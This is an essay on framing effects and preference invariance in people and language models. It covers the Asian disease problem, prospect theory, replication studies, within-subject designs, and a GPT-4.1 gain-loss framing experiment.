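# Framing Effects, Preference Reversals and Prompt Sensitivity: Must Beliefs and Preferences Survive Rewording?

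## Attitudes, descriptions and the demand for invariance

A framing effect is a systematic shift in choice or judgment caused by describing the same options differently. Psychologists and economists have studied these effects in people for more than forty years, and researchers have more recently found similar shifts in large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The findings bear on an older question in decision theory and the philosophy of mind about what it takes to have a belief or preference, and whether a person or model whose answers change with the wording of the question has one.

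Suppose a physician must recommend either surgery or radiation for lung cancer. She reads that out of 100 surgical patients, 90 survive the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Out of 100 radiation patients, all survive the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. She recommends surgery. A month later she reads the same results given as deaths, with each figure equal to 100 minus the number of survivors. Now 10 of the 100 surgical patients die during or soon after the operation, and none die during radiation. This time she recommends radiation.

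This physician is invented, but there must be many like her. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1981), in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, describes an experiment with these treatments in which 84% of the physicians who saw survival figures preferred surgery, compared with 50% of those who saw the same data presented as deaths. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 34 in every 100 physicians would have answered differently if they had read the other sheet.

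Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, four problems based on a famous one about a disease outbreak. In a problem of this type, a storm threatens 600 units of city equipment. One plan saves 200 units for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves none. The loss wording describes the first plan as losing 400 units for certain. GPT-4.1 picked the sure plan in all 120 runs with the gain wording, but in only 46 of 120 with the loss wording.

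One might conclude that the physician did not prefer surgery and GPT-4.1 did not prefer the sure plan, because neither had a belief or preference and each only responded to the wording. Whether the evidence supports this depends partly on what it takes to have a preference and partly on what the experiments measured.

### What an attitude is

Philosophers use "attitude" to mean a mental state, such as a belief or a preference, that is directed at some content. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) describes belief as the attitude of regarding something as true. Belief need not involve reflection. Nearly everyone believes that they have a head, for example, but few people dwell on it. Different attitudes can share the same content, as when one person hopes what another fears. A preference is a comparative attitude, which ranks one thing above another.

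The content of a belief is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss", which mean the same and so express the same proposition. An English speaker and a German speaker who sincerely assent to these sentences share a belief. Likewise, if "90 of 100 survive" and "10 of 100 die" express one proposition, then a physician who believes the first already believes the second, and it is hard to see how reading the second could give her a reason to change her mind. Some writers on framing, however, deny that the two descriptions express one proposition.

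Philosophers disagree about what it is to have an attitude. On the dispositional view, to believe that it is raining is to be disposed to act and speak as though it were raining (recent versions add dispositions to think and feel). Interpretationists, most famously Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that someone has a belief when attributing it to them is part of the best way to make sense of what they do. On the representational view, which Jerry Fodor defended, to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content that plays the right role, for instance by being available for drawing conclusions and working out how to achieve goals.

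These views explain the physician's inconsistency differently. A dispositionalist will want to know how she behaves across a great many situations, and the two sheets are only a tiny sample of those. Dennett and Davidson both allow that incompatible interpretations can fit a person equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which is correct. A representationalist can say that she had the same representation of the survival rates both times, and that the inconsistency arose somewhere between that representation and her recommendation. The views also require different evidence that a machine has beliefs. Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess computer would have them, if attributing them gave a simple and fairly accurate way to predict its moves. A representationalist would need more evidence than successful prediction from the outside.

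Psychologists approach the matter by asking where preferences come from. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), borrows a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them". Similarly, values might exist as body temperature does, and people read them with some error. People might know them directly, as they know the multiplication table, or they might construct them when asked. Slovic thinks the research on choice fits the third umpire best, and Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, says the same of beliefs as well as preferences. But Tversky says only that people do not *always* have well-defined preferences beforehand, and a preference that someone forms on being asked may be real enough from then on.

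### Two principles of invariance

Description invariance is the principle that preferences should not depend on how the options are described. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, gives the standard statement that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". They count two descriptions as representing the same problem if the decision maker would, on reflection, see them that way.

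Arrow calls the property extensionality and considers it so elementary that economists hardly notice relying on it. Suppose that a shopper's income and all prices double. She can afford the same baskets of goods as before, so economists confidently infer that she will buy the same one. Only the description of what she can afford, in terms of prices and income, has changed.

Procedure invariance concerns how people are asked for their preferences. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, first published in 1988, state it as follows: "Normatively equivalent procedures for assessing preferences should give rise to the same preference order." They compare this to finding out which of two stones is heavier, either by putting them on opposite sides of a pan balance or by weighing each separately. If the methods disagreed, the natural conclusion would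 be that at least one was faulty. Preferences often violate procedure invariance. In a study Tversky reports, 71% of people chose an 8-in-9 chance of 4 dollars over a 1-in-9 chance of 40 dollars, yet 67% put a higher selling price on the 40-dollar bet.

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, has description invariance built into it. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out, the expected utility of an act *A* is

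$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where the first factor is the probability of outcome *o* if the person does *A*, and the second is that outcome's utility, a number for how strongly the person prefers it. The entry's example is a walker who is wondering whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, being wet has 0, and being dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather does. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

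Suppose the walker values the umbrella outcome at 5 when a friend calls it "staying dry" and at 3 when the friend calls it "lugging that thing around". Leaving the umbrella is worth 4, so taking it is better under the first phrase and worse under the second. The theory doesn't allow this, because its formula assigns utilities to outcomes and has no term for how they are described. The entry treats outcomes as sets of possibilities, so two phrases that pick out the same possibilities name a single outcome, which can have only one utility.

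That explains why, as Tversky and Kahneman point out, theorists rarely list invariance as an axiom. They assume it as soon as they write an option down as a set of payoffs and probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman rank it highest among four principles behind the theory. Counterexamples led several theorists to drop cancellation, the rule that a chooser should ignore any circumstance in which the options turn out the same. Others dropped transitivity, the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Most of these theorists kept invariance and dominance, the rule that a chooser should take an option that is better in one circumstance and at least as good in all the rest.

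People violate both invariance and dominance, sometimes in a single experiment. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 respondents to imagine facing two decisions at once. The first was between a sure gain of 240 dollars and a 25% chance of gaining 1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of 750 dollars and a 75% chance of losing 1,000. In all, 73% chose the sure gain in the first and the gamble in the second. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning 240 dollars and a 75% chance of losing 760. The reverse pair, which 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning 250 dollars and a 75% chance of losing 750, so it is ten dollars better whether the gamble is won or lost. When respondents saw the combined options, they always chose the better one.

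The paper argues that wording affects choices because people don't convert options into a standard form before comparing them. Vision does make such a conversion, which is why someone who looks at a white circle from a sharp angle in dim light still sees it as round and white. If people did the same with options, say by turning every death rate into a survival rate before comparing treatments, wording would make no difference. It would also make no difference if they simply went by average payoffs, but they don't do that either.

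Invariance is therefore a demand on *rational* preference. Slovic notes that, formally, we can represent a person's preferences as maximizing utility only if they stay stable across equivalent descriptions and equivalent procedures. The mathematics does not imply that a person who fails this demand has no preferences.

### Putting a question to a language model

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Chandramouli and Gernand began their prompt with a short instruction telling the model that it was a participant in a decision-making study and should answer only "A" or "B". They then gave the scenario and the two options in random order.

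Apart from what it retains from training, the model can use only the text in its context window, which holds the limited amount it can process at once. Each new conversation starts with an empty window. Some commercial chatbots copy notes from one conversation to the next, but experimenters usually avoid this, and Chandramouli and Gernand started a new conversation for every run. The physician might remember last month's sheet and notice an inconsistency, but GPT-4.1 could not do so because nothing carried over from the gain wording to the loss wording.

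The program produces an answer by sampling, which means drawing a token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The program raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.7 and "B" 0.3. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them to 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 0.84 and 0.16. At temperatures close to zero, the answer is almost always "A". The size of a wording effect can therefore depend on the temperature as well as the wording. Chandramouli and Gernand used a temperature of 1.0 so that repeated runs could differ, and they warn that decision-support tools often run at lower temperatures, where models may behave differently.

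Because of sampling, a model can also answer "A" and then "B" to the same prompt. Anyone who claims that wording changed an answer therefore needs to know how often repeating the prompt would have changed it. Zhang, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, made that comparison for high-stakes advice and found that switching between gain and loss wording changed the answers substantially more often than repeating the same prompt did.

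Conversational models answer directly, while reasoning models are trained to work through a problem, often at length, before answering. Many current systems can do either, and Chandramouli and Gernand switched off the thinking step in the one model where they needed to. They also cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in which gain-loss wording affected the conversational models but not the reasoning models. GPT-4.1's result of 46 out of 120 came from a model answering without this reasoning step.

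### Measuring the size of a shift

For choices between a sure option and a gamble, the simplest measure is the framing gap, which is the percentage choosing the sure option under gain wording minus the percentage choosing it under loss wording. GPT-4.1 went from 100% to 38%, a gap of 62 percentage points. The physicians' drop from 84% to 50% is a gap of 34 percentage points, but a relative fall of about 40%. The gap can be zero even when people switch, because switches in opposite directions cancel out.

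Many studies ask for ratings or prices instead, so there are no percentages to subtract. Researchers often use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If patients rate a treatment 6 out of 10 on average under one wording and 5 under another, with a standard deviation of 2, *d* is 0.5. If the standard deviation were 4, the same one-point difference would give a *d* of 0.25.

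Researchers can convert *d* into an approximate difference in percentage points. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, converts a *d* of 0.60 into a correlation of 0.28, and then into the difference between rates of 36% and 64%, or 28 points. Readers can then compare a pooled result from many human studies with a gap in points from a single model.

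## The Asian disease problem and how well it replicates

The storm problem that GPT-4.1 answered is modelled on one that Tversky and Kahneman gave to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). In the problem, the United States is preparing for an unusual Asian disease that experts expect to kill 600 people, and the students must choose between two programs to combat it. The first group of 152 students read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving no one. Program A was chosen by 72% of them.

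A second group of 155 students read the same story with the programs described differently. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, the sure program. C has the same outcome as A, since 400 deaths out of 600 leave 200 survivors, and D is likewise equivalent to B. The framing gap, which is the difference between the two groups in the share choosing the sure program, is 50 percentage points.

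Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, repeats a story Kahneman told decades later, in which Tversky got the result again with public-health officials. When Tversky pointed out that their answers were inconsistent, the officials were embarrassed and had nothing to say.

Neither choice is a mistake in itself. As Gaines puts it, "Risk aversion is a taste, not an error." Every program has the same expected number of survivors, because a one-third chance of saving 600 people saves 200 on average. Someone may choose the sure option because a two-thirds chance of losing everyone is too terrible to risk, or choose the gamble because they won't accept 400 deaths while there is still a chance of preventing them.

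The trouble comes from combining the two majority answers. Suppose someone assigns a utility of 1 to everyone surviving, 0 to no one surviving, and *u* to 200 people surviving. The gamble then has an expected utility of one-third. Someone who prefers A must have a *u* above one-third, and someone who prefers D must have a *u* below it, so no single value of *u* fits both. If *u* were exactly one-third, the person could pick either program without contradiction, but then there would be no reason for the pick to follow the wording. (No student in the experiment contradicted themselves, as each saw only one version.)

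### How prospect theory explains the shift

Kahneman and Tversky had published prospect theory two years earlier to describe how people actually choose, not how they should. Under the theory, people choose in two stages. They first frame the problem, which includes settling on a reference point, a neutral outcome from which they judge other outcomes as gains or losses. They then evaluate the options by giving each outcome a value and each probability a weight.

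In the disease problem, the wording suggests the reference point. "200 people will be saved" encourages readers to compare the outcome with the 600 deaths that experts expect, so they see survivors as gains. When the wording is "400 people will die", the suggested comparison is with a world in which nobody has died yet, so readers see deaths as losses.

The value function then has a different shape on each side of the reference point. Kühberger gives the version with the median estimates that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992:

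$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

The exponent of 0.88 makes each further life count for slightly less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss count for more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. These estimates come from gambles for money, so applying them to lives is only an illustration.

Under the gain wording, saving 200 people for certain has a value of 200^0.88, or about 105.9. Saving all 600 has a value of about 278.5, and a one-third chance of that has a value of about 92.8, so the sure program rates higher. Under the loss wording, 400 certain deaths have a value of −2.25 × 400^0.88, or about −438.5. The value of 600 deaths is about −626.6, and a two-thirds chance of that has a value of about −417.7, so the gamble rates higher.

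The flip comes entirely from the exponent. Saving 200 people is worth 38% of the value of saving 600, which is more than the gamble's one-third. Losing 400 is 70% as bad as losing 600, which is worse than the gamble's two-thirds. Loss aversion, the greater weight of losses, plays no part here because its factor of 2.25 multiplies both loss options and cancels out, though people often credit it with the effect. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which the average estimate of this factor is 1.955. With that figure, or any other positive number, the gamble would still be the better of the two loss options.

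Animals also choose differently when their reference point changes. Kühberger describes an experiment in which Marsh and Kacelnik (2002) got starlings used to receiving either one or seven pellets of food for pecking a key. The birds then chose between four pellets for certain and an even chance of two or six. Four pellets are a gain for a bird that expects one and a loss for a bird that expects seven. The starlings' choices shifted in the same direction as people's do. This supports the idea of a reference point, but because the experiment used no words, it can't show that sentences about saving and dying change people's reference points.

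Prospect theory's second ingredient is the weighting of probabilities. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones, while certainty keeps its full weight of 1. Suppose, for illustration, that a one-third chance gets a weight of 0.30 and a two-thirds chance gets 0.60. The gamble then becomes less attractive when it promises lives and less frightening when it threatens deaths, so both preferences get stronger:

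| Wording | Program | Chosen by | Value, with plain probabilities | Value, with weights of 0.30 and 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | A: 200 saved | 72% | 105.9 | 105.9 |
| Gain | B: one-third chance that 600 are saved | 28% | 92.8 | 83.5 |
| Loss | C: 400 die | 22% | −438.5 | −438.5 |
| Loss | D: two-thirds chance that 600 die | 78% | −417.7 | −375.9 |

These weights would produce the effect even if every life counted equally. The gamble would be worth 0.30 × 600 = 180 lives saved, against 200 for certain, or 0.60 × 600 = 360 lives lost, against 400 for certain. DeKay (2026) says in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* that prospect theory can explain the effect with the value function, the weighting function or both. Choices in the original problem don't show which explanation is correct.

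With other probabilities, weighting can change the predicted choice. Suppose the gamble offers only a 1% chance of saving everyone, and the sure program saves 6 people. Without weighting, the sure program is worth 4.8 and the gamble 2.8. But if people give the 1% chance a weight of 0.05, the gamble is worth 13.9, and they should take it even under the gain wording. The 1992 version of the theory therefore predicts that people will seek risk for unlikely gains and avoid it for unlikely losses.

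The evidence for this is mixed. *The effects of framing, reflection, probability, and payoff on risk preference*, a meta-analysis by Kühberger, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Perner (1999), found that at higher probabilities people were more cautious about gains and took more risks over losses, as the theory implies. But low probabilities did not reverse the usual framing effect. More recently, *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect* examined an inverted-U pattern, in which the effect is largest at moderate probabilities and smaller near 1% or 99%. Overweighting small probabilities would produce this pattern if it were strong enough to weaken the effect but not to reverse it.

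### Pooling the studies

Hundreds of papers have reported experiments of this kind. Kühberger's first meta-analysis, from 1998, covered more than 100 studies with about 30,000 participants and found an average *d* of 0.31, which corresponds to a gap of about 15 percentage points, less than a third of the original 50. However, it included a wide variety of framing tasks, many only loosely related to the disease problem. The 1999 meta-analysis covered more than 40 studies with tasks closer to the original. In those studies, 63% chose the sure gain and 41% the sure loss, a gap of 22 points.

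Averages like these will be too high if journals mostly accept studies that find an effect, a problem known as publication bias. Steiger and Kühberger (2018) therefore reanalysed the 1998 data with a method called p-curve, which uses only the statistically significant results. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05. If the effect is real and the studies are large enough, many of the significant *p*-values will be far below 0.05. If researchers have tried different analyses until they got a significant result, the values will tend to bunch just under 0.05. P-curve estimates the size of the effect from the shape of this distribution.

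This correction raised the estimate from 0.31 to 0.52, although corrections of this sort usually lower it. Steiger and Kühberger also pooled the experiments published in 2016 and got 0.56. They conclude that framing has no replicability crisis. I think they're right, though the rise should be interpreted with some care.

P-curve leaves out every study that did not reach significance, and framing tasks differ greatly in strength, with estimates from 0.16 to 0.91 in the same reanalysis. Part of the increase may therefore come from dropping tasks with weak effects.

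### Running the same experiment again

A cleaner test is to repeat one experiment in many places and report every result. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) did this for thirteen psychological effects, using 36 samples totaling 6,344 participants. All the teams ran the same procedure in a web browser. For the disease problem, they named the participants' own country instead of the United States and dropped the word "Asian".

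The effect replicated with a *d* of 0.60, against 1.13 in the original experiment. By Kühberger's conversion, the shift fell from 49 points to about 28. It was significant in 86% of the samples, and no sample had a significant shift in the opposite direction. The results varied no more between samples than would be expected by chance, and they did not detectably differ between laboratory and online participants, or between participants in the United States and elsewhere. The same project did not replicate every effect it tested. Showing people an American flag did not make them more conservative, and showing them pictures of money did not make them more supportive of the social system, although earlier studies had reported both effects.

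If the wording is identical everywhere, the result might depend on some detail of it. DeKay, Rubinchik and colleagues (2022) instead varied the problem in *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies*. A metastudy consists of many tiny studies, each with a different combination of features drawn from a large set. In their first metastudy, the thing at risk could be human lives, animals, crops or an investment. The amounts ranged from a tenth of the standard figure to ten times that figure, and the 13 probabilities appeared as fractions, percentages or words. The order and layout of the options also varied.

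The gap averaged about 26 points across all these variations, close to the figure from the 36 samples, so the effect does not depend on the number 600, on fractions or on disease. But when the researchers replaced the sure option with a slightly risky one, the effect became up to twice as large. Prospect theory predicts a smaller effect, because the safer option should lose the special weight that people give to certainty. The metastudies therefore weaken the case for prospect theory, the best-known explanation of the effect, even though they strengthen the evidence for the effect itself.

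Nearly all of these choices are hypothetical, since no experimenter can put 600 lives at risk. Kühberger and colleagues (2002) compared real with imaginary money and found the usual framing effect with both, but only when the sums were large. When the sums were small, people took the gamble under either wording.

### The disease problem during a pandemic

In spring 2020, when the scenario was no longer far-fetched, a worldwide survey called COVIDiSTRESS included the disease problem, and two teams analysed the answers. Im and Chen (2022), whose results Kühberger reports, used data from more than 100,000 people in 49 countries and found an effect of 0.61 in Cohen's *h*, which measures the difference between two proportions. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, used stricter inclusion rules, which left 88,181 people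 from 47 countries, and found a *d* of 0.69. If the percentages choosing an option in the two versions were equally far above and below 50%, both figures would mean a gap of about 30 percentage points. Because both analyses use the same survey, they count as one very large replication.

Rachev and colleagues found that the effect varied between countries, whereas Klein and colleagues had found no variation beyond chance. The two findings are compatible, because most of Klein's samples were American and had only about 100 people each, too few to detect modest differences. The later survey also has a weakness, because it recruited participants through social media and nearly three-quarters of them were women.

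Gaines got a very different result that autumn. He asked 1,000 respondents to a large American election survey to imagine being in charge of pandemic policy for their state. Ending all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week. Of two gentler ways to loosen the rules, one would save 200 of those 600 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all of them. Other respondents read the same options described in terms of deaths, and a third group read both descriptions. The gap between the gain and loss versions was about 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

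The sample was large enough to detect the usual effect. If the three versions went to equal numbers of people, chance could shift the gap by roughly 8 points either way, so a true gap of 28 points would be very unlikely to come out as 5. The wording also affected respondents' choices. More of them chose the sure option in the version that mentioned both deaths and survivors than in either of the others, which Gaines had not expected.

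He had suspected that people would choose more carefully, and so more consistently, once the problem felt real, but his own data give little support for this. The gap was about 20 points among the 134 respondents who had lost a friend, relative or co-worker to the disease, and 6 points among those who had not. The bereaved group was too small for this difference to mean much by itself, but Rachev and colleagues likewise found a slightly larger framing effect among people who were more worried about the virus.

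The wording may have played a part. "Save 200 of those 600 people" reminds the reader of the other 400, and in several experiments the effect shrank or disappeared when the sure option stated both outcomes, although DeKay found that some of it can remain. Gaines doubts that this is the main reason, because the results differed most from those of 1981 in the loss version, where he had not added the reminder. His question was also about reopening the economy, on which many Americans already had firm opinions by then.

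Gaines compares his result with 11 other estimates from 2020, taken from six articles. None is as large as the original effect, but most are at least as large as the one that Klein and colleagues found. His study is therefore the exception. It suggests that changing the scenario and phrasing can remove most of the effect even when the numbers stay the same, but it doesn't show that real emergencies stop people from being influenced by framing.

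### Shifts, reversals and people who stay put

The majority choice reversed in the 1981 experiment, but many later studies count as replications without such a reversal. Kühberger imagines an experiment with two groups of 30, in which 10 people in one group choose the sure gain and 3 in the other choose the sure loss. The difference is statistically significant and in the expected direction, yet most people gamble under both wordings. Prospect theory, at least with the numbers used above, predicts that most people would prefer the sure gain.

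The shift towards the gamble under loss wording replicates reliably. In problems like the original, it is now between 20 and 30 percentage points, about half of what Tversky and Kahneman first found. The majority preference still reverses in the 1999 averages, but the majorities are much smaller, with 63% choosing the sure gain and 59% choosing the risky loss.

Kühberger also objects that researchers pay too little attention to people whose choices don't fit the predicted pattern. Prospect theory contains no account of error, so on a strict reading everyone should take the sure option in the gain frame and the risky option in the loss frame. Roughly a quarter of the original students did otherwise. Tversky and Kahneman partly allowed for this by warning that their value function and weights would describe some individuals badly, but nobody has found a reliable way to identify those individuals.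 Thinking styles and attitudes to risk aren't consistently related to susceptibility to framing, and even skill with numbers makes little difference. When Huizenga and colleagues (2023) tested four formal models against one another, a mixture of the models fitted most people's choices better than any single one.

Many people may also choose consistently even when the group average changes with the wording. Based on the 1999 figures, up to 78 in every 100 people could have made the same choice whichever version they read.

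## Comparing groups, comparing one person's answers, and asking a model once

The figure of 78 in 100 is only an upper limit, because the experiments behind it mostly used a between-subject design, in which each person answers one version of the problem. In a within-subject design, the same person answers both versions. A between-subject experiment can show that two groups answered differently, but it can't show that any particular person is inconsistent.

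### What two percentages imply about individuals

Group percentages do limit how many people the wording could have affected. Take the 1981 figures for the sure program, 72% under the gain wording and 22% under the loss wording, and suppose the groups were alike, so that each would have answered as the other did if it had read the other version. Let *s* be the percentage of people who would take the sure program under both wordings. Let *p* be the percentage who would make the predicted switch, from the sure program under gain wording to the gamble under loss wording, and let *r* be the percentage who would switch the opposite way. Then

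$$s + p = 72, \qquad s + r = 22$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *p* − *r* = 50. Since *r* can't be negative, *p* is at least 50, and since *s* can't be negative, *p* is at most 72. So between 50% and 72% of people would take the sure program under the gain wording and the gamble under the loss wording.

At the lower limit, nobody switches the opposite way and half of people are consistent. At the upper limit, another 22% switch the opposite way and only 6% are consistent. The results fit both limits and everything between them. With about 150 people in each group, chance could also move the 50-point gap by about 10 points either way. The pooled figures from 1999, 63% and 41%, leave a wider range, with between 22% and 59% of people making the predicted switch.

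### The same people, asked twice

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave both versions of the disease problem to 292 Princeton students during a one-hour questionnaire. The versions came about 50 minutes apart, with unrelated tasks in between, and half the students saw each version first. The programs had different names in each version so that repeated labels would not reveal the connection. 72% of the students chose the same program both times. Of the 28% who switched, three-quarters switched in the predicted direction. LeBoeuf and Shafir note that Frisch in 1993 and Stanovich and West in 1998 had found similar proportions.

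About 21% of the students therefore made the predicted switch and 7% made the opposite one. Some people would change their answer even if they read the same version twice, and there is no obvious reason for such changes to favor one direction. If these changes go both ways equally often, about 7% of the students made the predicted switch by chance, and the wording changed the answers of about 14%.

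Of the students who read about lives saved first, 75% took the sure program, compared with 43% of those who read about lives lost first. By the reasoning above, at least 32% of students would have answered differently if they had started with the other version. But only 21% made the predicted switch after seeing both versions.

Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, found a similar reduction among 89 students at Wichita State University. In first answers alone, 76% chose the sure program under the gain wording and 27% under the loss wording. With both answers from everyone included, the figures were 62% and 34%.

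The same students also chose between lotteries decided by drawing a colored marble from a jar. In one pair, the better lottery paid at least as much as the other for every color. The second pair was the same two lotteries, but some colors that paid the same amount were merged into one. This hid the advantage, because the better lottery now had one winning color and two losing ones, while the worse lottery had two winning colors and one losing one. The share of students who chose the better lottery fell from 96% in the first pair to 33% in the second.

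The table gives the percentage-point difference between the two versions in the share of people who chose the sure program or the better lottery. Because about half the students saw each version first, readers can calculate the difference in second answers from the published figures.

| Problem | Study | First answers | All answers | Second answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | LeBoeuf and Shafir | 32 | 14 | −4 |
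| Disease | Lambdin and Shaffer | 49 | 28 | 8 |
| Lotteries | Lambdin and Shaffer | 57 | 63 | 69 |

If students had forgotten their first answer to the disease problem, the wording should have affected their second answers as much as their first. If they had all repeated their first answer, the gap between the two wordings would have been just as large but reversed, because the students who read the gain wording second had read the loss wording first. The results were roughly halfway between these extremes.

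The effect did not shrink at all with the lotteries, probably because hardly anyone noticed that the two pairs were the same. Lambdin and Shaffer showed both versions of each problem to another 72 students and asked them what the researcher hoped to find. Even with lenient marking, only 32% guessed correctly for the disease problem and 3% for the lotteries. One student wrongly thought the purpose of the disease problem had to do with how many people would die under each program, yet was very confident and rated the design "completely transparent".

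Researchers usually try to hide the connection with filler questions or a delay. According to Aczel, Szollosi and Bago's *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*, they do this because they assume that people who discover the purpose of the test will override their first answer and choose coherently. Lambdin and Shaffer's results suggest that putting the versions close together is not enough to make people do so. They found no significant difference between students who saw both versions on one page and those who saw them on separate pages, although the sample was too small to detect a difference much below 20 points.

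Gosling and Moutier (2017), in *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling*, likewise found a framing effect when the same people saw both wordings. They gave 96 students in Paris four choices about keeping or gambling 50 euros. Each choice came first for one group, so the researchers could compare first answers between groups as well as compare each person's own answers. The wording affected choices in both analyses when the gamble offered a 70% chance of keeping the money, but in neither when the chance was 30%.

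### Who stays consistent

LeBoeuf and Shafir also measured need for cognition, a questionnaire score for how much people enjoy effortful thinking. On the disease problem, 79% of the students with higher scores gave the same answer to both wordings, compared with 65% of those with lower scores. But the wording affected the first answers of both groups equally.

Making people think harder didn't reduce framing effects either. In another experiment, LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 365 students up to seven framing problems, each in only one version, and asked half of the students to justify their choices. They ran 28 statistical tests of whether need for cognition or giving reasons changed the effect. Only one was significant, and it showed a larger effect among students who gave reasons. Kühberger likewise reports no consistent link between thinking style and framing.

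Stanovich and West found that people who avoided framing effects scored higher on cognitive ability. LeBoeuf and Shafir object that this result, too, is about consistency between two answers, and doesn't show whether the frame has less effect on the first answer of people with higher ability. Even their greater consistency may depend on remembering the earlier problem. When Levin and colleagues (2002) gave students the two versions a week apart, those with a high need for cognition were no more consistent than the rest.

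A student who gives the same answer to both versions may therefore still have been swayed by the wording. If switchers were equally common in both orders, they account for only 14 points of the 32-point gap in students' first answers in LeBoeuf and Shafir's experiment. The other 18 points must come from students who gave the same answer twice, and whose answer depended partly on which version they read first. Those who started with lives saved were more likely to choose the sure program twice, and those who started with lives lost were more likely to choose the gamble twice. Within-subject experiments can thus underestimate the influence of wording, and between-subject experiments leave the number of inconsistent people uncertain.

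### When people see that the versions match

People might give different answers because they think the situations really differ. Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, tested this by having 31 students answer nine pairs of problems on a computer. For the disease problem, students rated their preference from 1 (definitely the sure program) to 10 (definitely the gamble). The average was 4.4 under the gain wording and 6.4 under the loss wording, and 65% of students rated the two versions differently. That percentage is much higher than LeBoeuf and Shafir's 28%, but a ten-point scale registers small shifts that a choice between two programs does not.

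Frisch then showed the students both versions together and asked whether they should treat the two the same way or differently. Only 10% answered "differently." Most students therefore rejected a distinction they had made in their own ratings, which Frisch calls a true framing effect.

The students did defend their answers to some other problems. One problem, given in two versions, asked how often they would play tennis over the next six months with a painful elbow. In one version they had paid 300 dollars to join a club, and in the other they just enjoyed playing. Most expected to play more if they had paid, and most also said the payment should make a difference. Economists would object that the money is gone either way, but these students rejected the principle that this makes the payment irrelevant, so they were not breaking a rule they accepted. Frisch calls this a pseudo framing effect.

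People can agree that two versions of a problem deserve the same answer without knowing what that answer should be. In some problems, a rule also determines the answer. Kahneman's *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2003) describes an experiment by the economist John List in which traders bid on two sets of baseball cards, one of which contained the other. Among traders who saw only one set, those shown the larger set tended to bid less than those shown the smaller one. Traders who saw both realized that the larger set must be worth more and bid more for it. Kahneman calls this "choosing by rule", as opposed to "choosing by liking", in which people take whatever appeals to them most.

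In the disease problem, the rule requires only that the two answers match. Someone who chose A and D could become consistent by changing either answer, and Frisch asks which of the two would reveal the person's true preference. Her students didn't have to decide that, because they only had to judge whether the two versions should be treated the same.

A tax example from the economist Thomas Schelling, which Kahneman discusses, shows how hard that decision can be. A tax schedule can treat childless households as standard and give families a reduction for each child, or it can treat a family with two children as standard and charge childless households extra. People want the reduction to be at least as large for the poor as for the rich, and they want the surcharge to be smaller for the poor. But the reduction and the surcharge are the same difference in tax, so it can't satisfy both wishes.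 People who see this know they must give something up, yet both preferences still appeal to their wish to protect the poor.

LeBoeuf and Shafir compare this to the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. A viewer who knows about both still cannot see them combined into one. People who know both descriptions of a choice often feel pulled back and forth in the same way. The public-health officials in Kahneman's story were in this position when Tversky pointed out their inconsistency. They did not defend their answers, but Kahneman does not say that they revised them either.

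These findings suggest that people seldom defend giving different answers to the two versions of the disease problem. They are weaker evidence that people correct the inconsistency, because many of the students whose second answer matched their first may have remembered the first and repeated it.

### Which design is closer to ordinary life

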